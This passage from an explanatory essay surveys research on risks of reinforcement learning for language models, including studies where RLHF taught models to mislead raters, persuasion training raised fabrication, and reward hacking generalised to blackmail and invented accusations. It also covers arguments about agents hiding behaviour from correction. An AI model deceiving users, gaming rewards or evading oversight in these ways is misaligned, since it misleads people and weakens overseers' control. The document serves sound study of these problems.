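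The players would struggle to teach it anything else. To teach it to play conservatively, they could only wait until it did so and then lose on purpose. They would have to decide how many cautious moves make a conservative style, and how badly to play when the program is only partly cautious. Losing on purpose also has little effect when the program is already ahead. If a win is worth 1 and the baseline is the program's chance of winning, $p$, losing to it on purpose gives its recent moves a weight of $1-p$. That is 0.5 in an even game, but only 0.01 when the program already had a 99% chance of winning. In RLHF, someone who wants conservative play picks the more conservative of two games.

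Byrnes is right that RLHF gives people a far more direct way to say what they want. But raters approve of what looks good to them, and they make mistakes. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $c$, and a rater approves correct answers at a rate $a$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The model's expected approval is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

With $c = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, this comes to 0.6. The model can reach 0.7 either by raising its accuracy $c$ to 0.75 or, with no change in accuracy, by making its wrong answers convincing enough to raise $f$ to 0.6. Unlike in Byrnes's Go games, where beating people is the only way to earn reward, a model in RLHF can earn reward by fooling people or by other means, and training will tend to find whichever is easier.

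### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this with questions about long stories. The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, with a reward model's scores as the reward. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question, with the story available, to decide which answer was right.

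After a model was trained with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences, people accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model sometimes supported its wrong answers with invented evidence. In a programming version of the experiment, people accepted faulty programs 18.3 percentage points more often after training.

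These numbers are now disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story. In the formula above, the model being trained had almost no way to raise $c$, so it could only raise $f$. When Chandna and colleagues used full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

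Wen's team responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check. The setup may be realistic for some tasks, but their original paper presented it as standard RLHF and didn't mention either restriction.

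The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. In another run, they combined Llama 3.1 with the shortened stories, and accuracy stayed near chance. They concluded that there was no reward hacking because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, but accuracy would also have stayed the same if the model had only learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, but they remain relevant to tasks where neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth.

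Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On political questions, for instance, weasel words increased by 9.8%. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on simulated feedback from users instead of paid raters. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

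### Rewarding a model for changing minds

Some training comes closer to Byrnes's Go games because the model earns its reward by overcoming a listener's resistance. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One language model played the prosecutor and another played the juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor presented arguments from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct format.

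The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror who started at a 0.1 probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability by 0.49 before training and 0.86 after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on. Sound methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

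When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the inventions than earlier ones. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than lying, and the reward did nothing to discourage such errors. The best remedies combined instructions about acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

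The juror in this experiment was a model, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used simulated audiences and found a similar trade-off when models competed for them. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened despite instructions to stay truthful.

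### Which kinds of reinforcement learning are dangerous

porby's concern, as described earlier, is how much room the optimiser has. This makes offline reinforcement learning less worrying than learning from new attempts, because a fixed record leaves the optimiser less to explore. It also means that developers can use a method safely without predicting exactly what the system will do. MuZero's moves may surprise its makers, for example, but they will still be chess moves.

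The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, answering the same forum question, named two kinds of reinforcement learning to avoid. One teaches a system clever strategies that people don't understand or wouldn't have thought of. The other uses outcome-based feedback that the system can exploit, and does exploit a significant part of the time. He was much less worried about people reviewing everything a system did and rating how good it seems, even though a system can exploit such ratings through flattery or well-chosen lies.

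Greenblatt's categories separate some uses of RLVR from others. In Helff and colleagues' toy-train puzzles, models learned to list the trains instead of finding a rule, which is a mild case of exploitable outcome feedback. The version with renamed trains used the same algorithm but mostly removed the danger. AlphaZero is most admired for discovering strategies that no human had taught it, but under Greenblatt's list that ability is also a reason for caution if a similar system acts outside a board game.

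He did not conclude that developers should use as little reinforcement learning as possible. A model trained without it might have to be much more intelligent to be equally useful, and he considered high intelligence a large part of the risk. He even suspected that, because of the expense, developers would do too little of the safer kind, in which people carefully judge each step of the work.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

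Turner's objection to Bostrom is about what reward does during training. In the policy-gradient formula, reward only affects how far the parameters move and in which direction. The calculation doesn't require the model to represent reward or want it. Turner wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward.

Gwern Branwen replied that AlphaZero as a whole optimises the reward, and that its network just stores the results of earlier searching. With enough time, the search would reach the end of every line of play and choose moves by the actual results, whatever the network had estimated. Programs of this type will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory.

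Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies on the network's learned estimates of who is winning, and that most of AlphaZero's strength does not come from searching for the reward directly. He pointed out that it still plays extremely well without the search. Another commenter on the post distinguished direct optimisation, which works out the best action at the time, from amortised optimisation, which follows habits formed during training. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use both.

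In the stones game, a program that searches and a program that has learned a fixed policy both take two stones from a pile of five. The rule then changes so that whoever takes the last stone loses. The searching program chooses its move by looking for the reward, so once it has the new rule, it works out that it should take one stone and leave four. The other program doesn't choose its move this way, and it goes on taking two until someone retrains it.

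The AlphaZero example doesn't settle the argument about wireheading, however, because the only way to earn the reward in Go is to win. Bostrom's warning is about systems that can get the reward without doing the task, such as an agent able to edit the file that stores its score. Language models trained with RLHF or RLVR normally answer without searching over rewards, so Turner's description fits them better than it fits AlphaZero. But a model can still exploit a faulty checker without seeking reward, out of a habit that training happened to reinforce.

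Turner also limited his claim to pretraining followed by light RLHF. A commenter asked about training on outcomes for so long that a system learns to pursue goals in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency, though he didn't think it would necessarily end in disaster. Training recipes from 2026 use extensive reinforcement learning, which is much closer to what the commenter described than light RLHF was.

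### Agents that learn mostly from experience

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents trained on the real consequences of their actions could become much more capable, but considers them more dangerous than language models. Pretraining teaches a language model to write as people write, so it picks up a good deal of ordinary human kindness. An agent that learned almost everything from rewards would know human kindness only as a fact about people. Unless its reward made kindness worthwhile in itself, it would be kind only when that was useful.

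Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward as a safeguard. As Byrnes reads their brief description, a small learning system would use people's verdicts of "good" or "bad" to weight perhaps a hundred measurable signals, such as body mass index or company profits. He objects that choosing carefully among weightings doesn't help if every one of them leads a powerful agent to behave badly. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness, for example, might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise.

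Developers currently handle such problems by watching for bad behaviour, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour. Rewarding only short-term results would make such concealment less likely, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

His argument is about agents nobody has built yet, and he is unsure whether he has understood the proposal. He also believes a safe reward function probably exists, since some very capable people have good values. Still, if he is right, moving from RLHF towards what Silver and Sutton consider fuller reinforcement learning would make systems harder to control.

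### Adversarial training as a remedy

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, never thought it would be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he names two basic weaknesses: people find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a model could behave well in training but later do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He worked on RLHF partly to encourage research on improvements, and he has long favoured adversarial training as one of them.

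Adversarial training is most useful against rare failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 100,000, and developers train it on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. The chance that none of them triggers the failure is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

Training will then usually miss the problem. An adversary that searches for dangerous prompts might find many of them, and developers can train the model to respond to them safely.

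Finding a failure is only useful if someone can recognise it. If raters can't tell that a program contains a hidden fault, they will approve it no matter how the adversary found the prompt. Christiano suggests giving raters better tools and help from AI systems to address this. The critic in RLAC combines both ideas by pointing out a possibly false claim for an outside validator to check.

An adversary can make training safer or more dangerous, depending on whose faults it searches for. Christiano proposes using an adversary to search for faults in the model, while in Byrnes's Go games the model itself is the adversary and searches for faults in people.

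Christiano also doubts that RLHF is less safe than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful. He suspects that the difference is small and that only experiments can measure it.

### What reward hacking does to wider behaviour

Self-play has produced some worrying text. Zhao and colleagues noticed several strange passages of reasoning from the Llama-3.1-8B version of Absolute Zero. In one, the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight, even if people no longer choose the training tasks.

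A few passages are weak evidence that self-play gave the model a hostile goal. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the model wrote such passages before training. Absolute Zero also rewards the proposer for puzzles that the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting others could simply describe the task.

There is better evidence about models that learn to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they also trained models on a version without the loopholes.

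They then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that monitors AI. In another, it could invent a violation by a human colleague to increase its influence. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse on these and other tests combined, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

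The effect also depended on how the training prompt described cheating. When the prompt told the models that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, they still learned to cheat, but their scores on the wider tests stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. The algorithm and the loopholes were the same, so the reward alone did not determine how the models learned to behave elsewhere. Another team found no benefit from such prompts with the models it tested, so the approach may not work in general.

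Jose and Stastny hoped to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not read the documents. Asking a model about its beliefs did not predict the effect of later training well.

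The experiment made cheating unusually easy to discover, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has such effects. But GRPO without the loopholes did not cause the problem, which shows that the loopholes mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the problem either. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which SFT on insecure code made a model give harmful and deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

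### The features that carry the risk

The experiments and arguments above point to three features that can make training dangerous: a reward that the model can exploit, room to discover unexpected strategies, and human mistakes that earn the model a reward. These features occur in different combinations.

| Training | Exploitable reward | Room to explore | Gains from people's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
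| Standard RLHF | Yes | Little, with few steps and a KL penalty | Yes, when raters approve bad answers |
| RLVR with a sound checker | Hardly | More than standard RLHF | No |
| AlphaZero | No | A great deal, within the game | No |
| AlphaZero trained against people | No | A great deal, within the game | Yes, in every game |
| Training to persuade people | Yes, if false claims work | Depends on the length and setting | Yes |

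AlphaZero, the standard example of true reinforcement learning, has only one of these features, and the rules of the game confine it. Training an agent to persuade people in the real world could combine all three. A company could also combine them without ever using a policy gradient, by repeatedly having a model write advertisements, keeping the ones that led to the most sales and running SFT on them.
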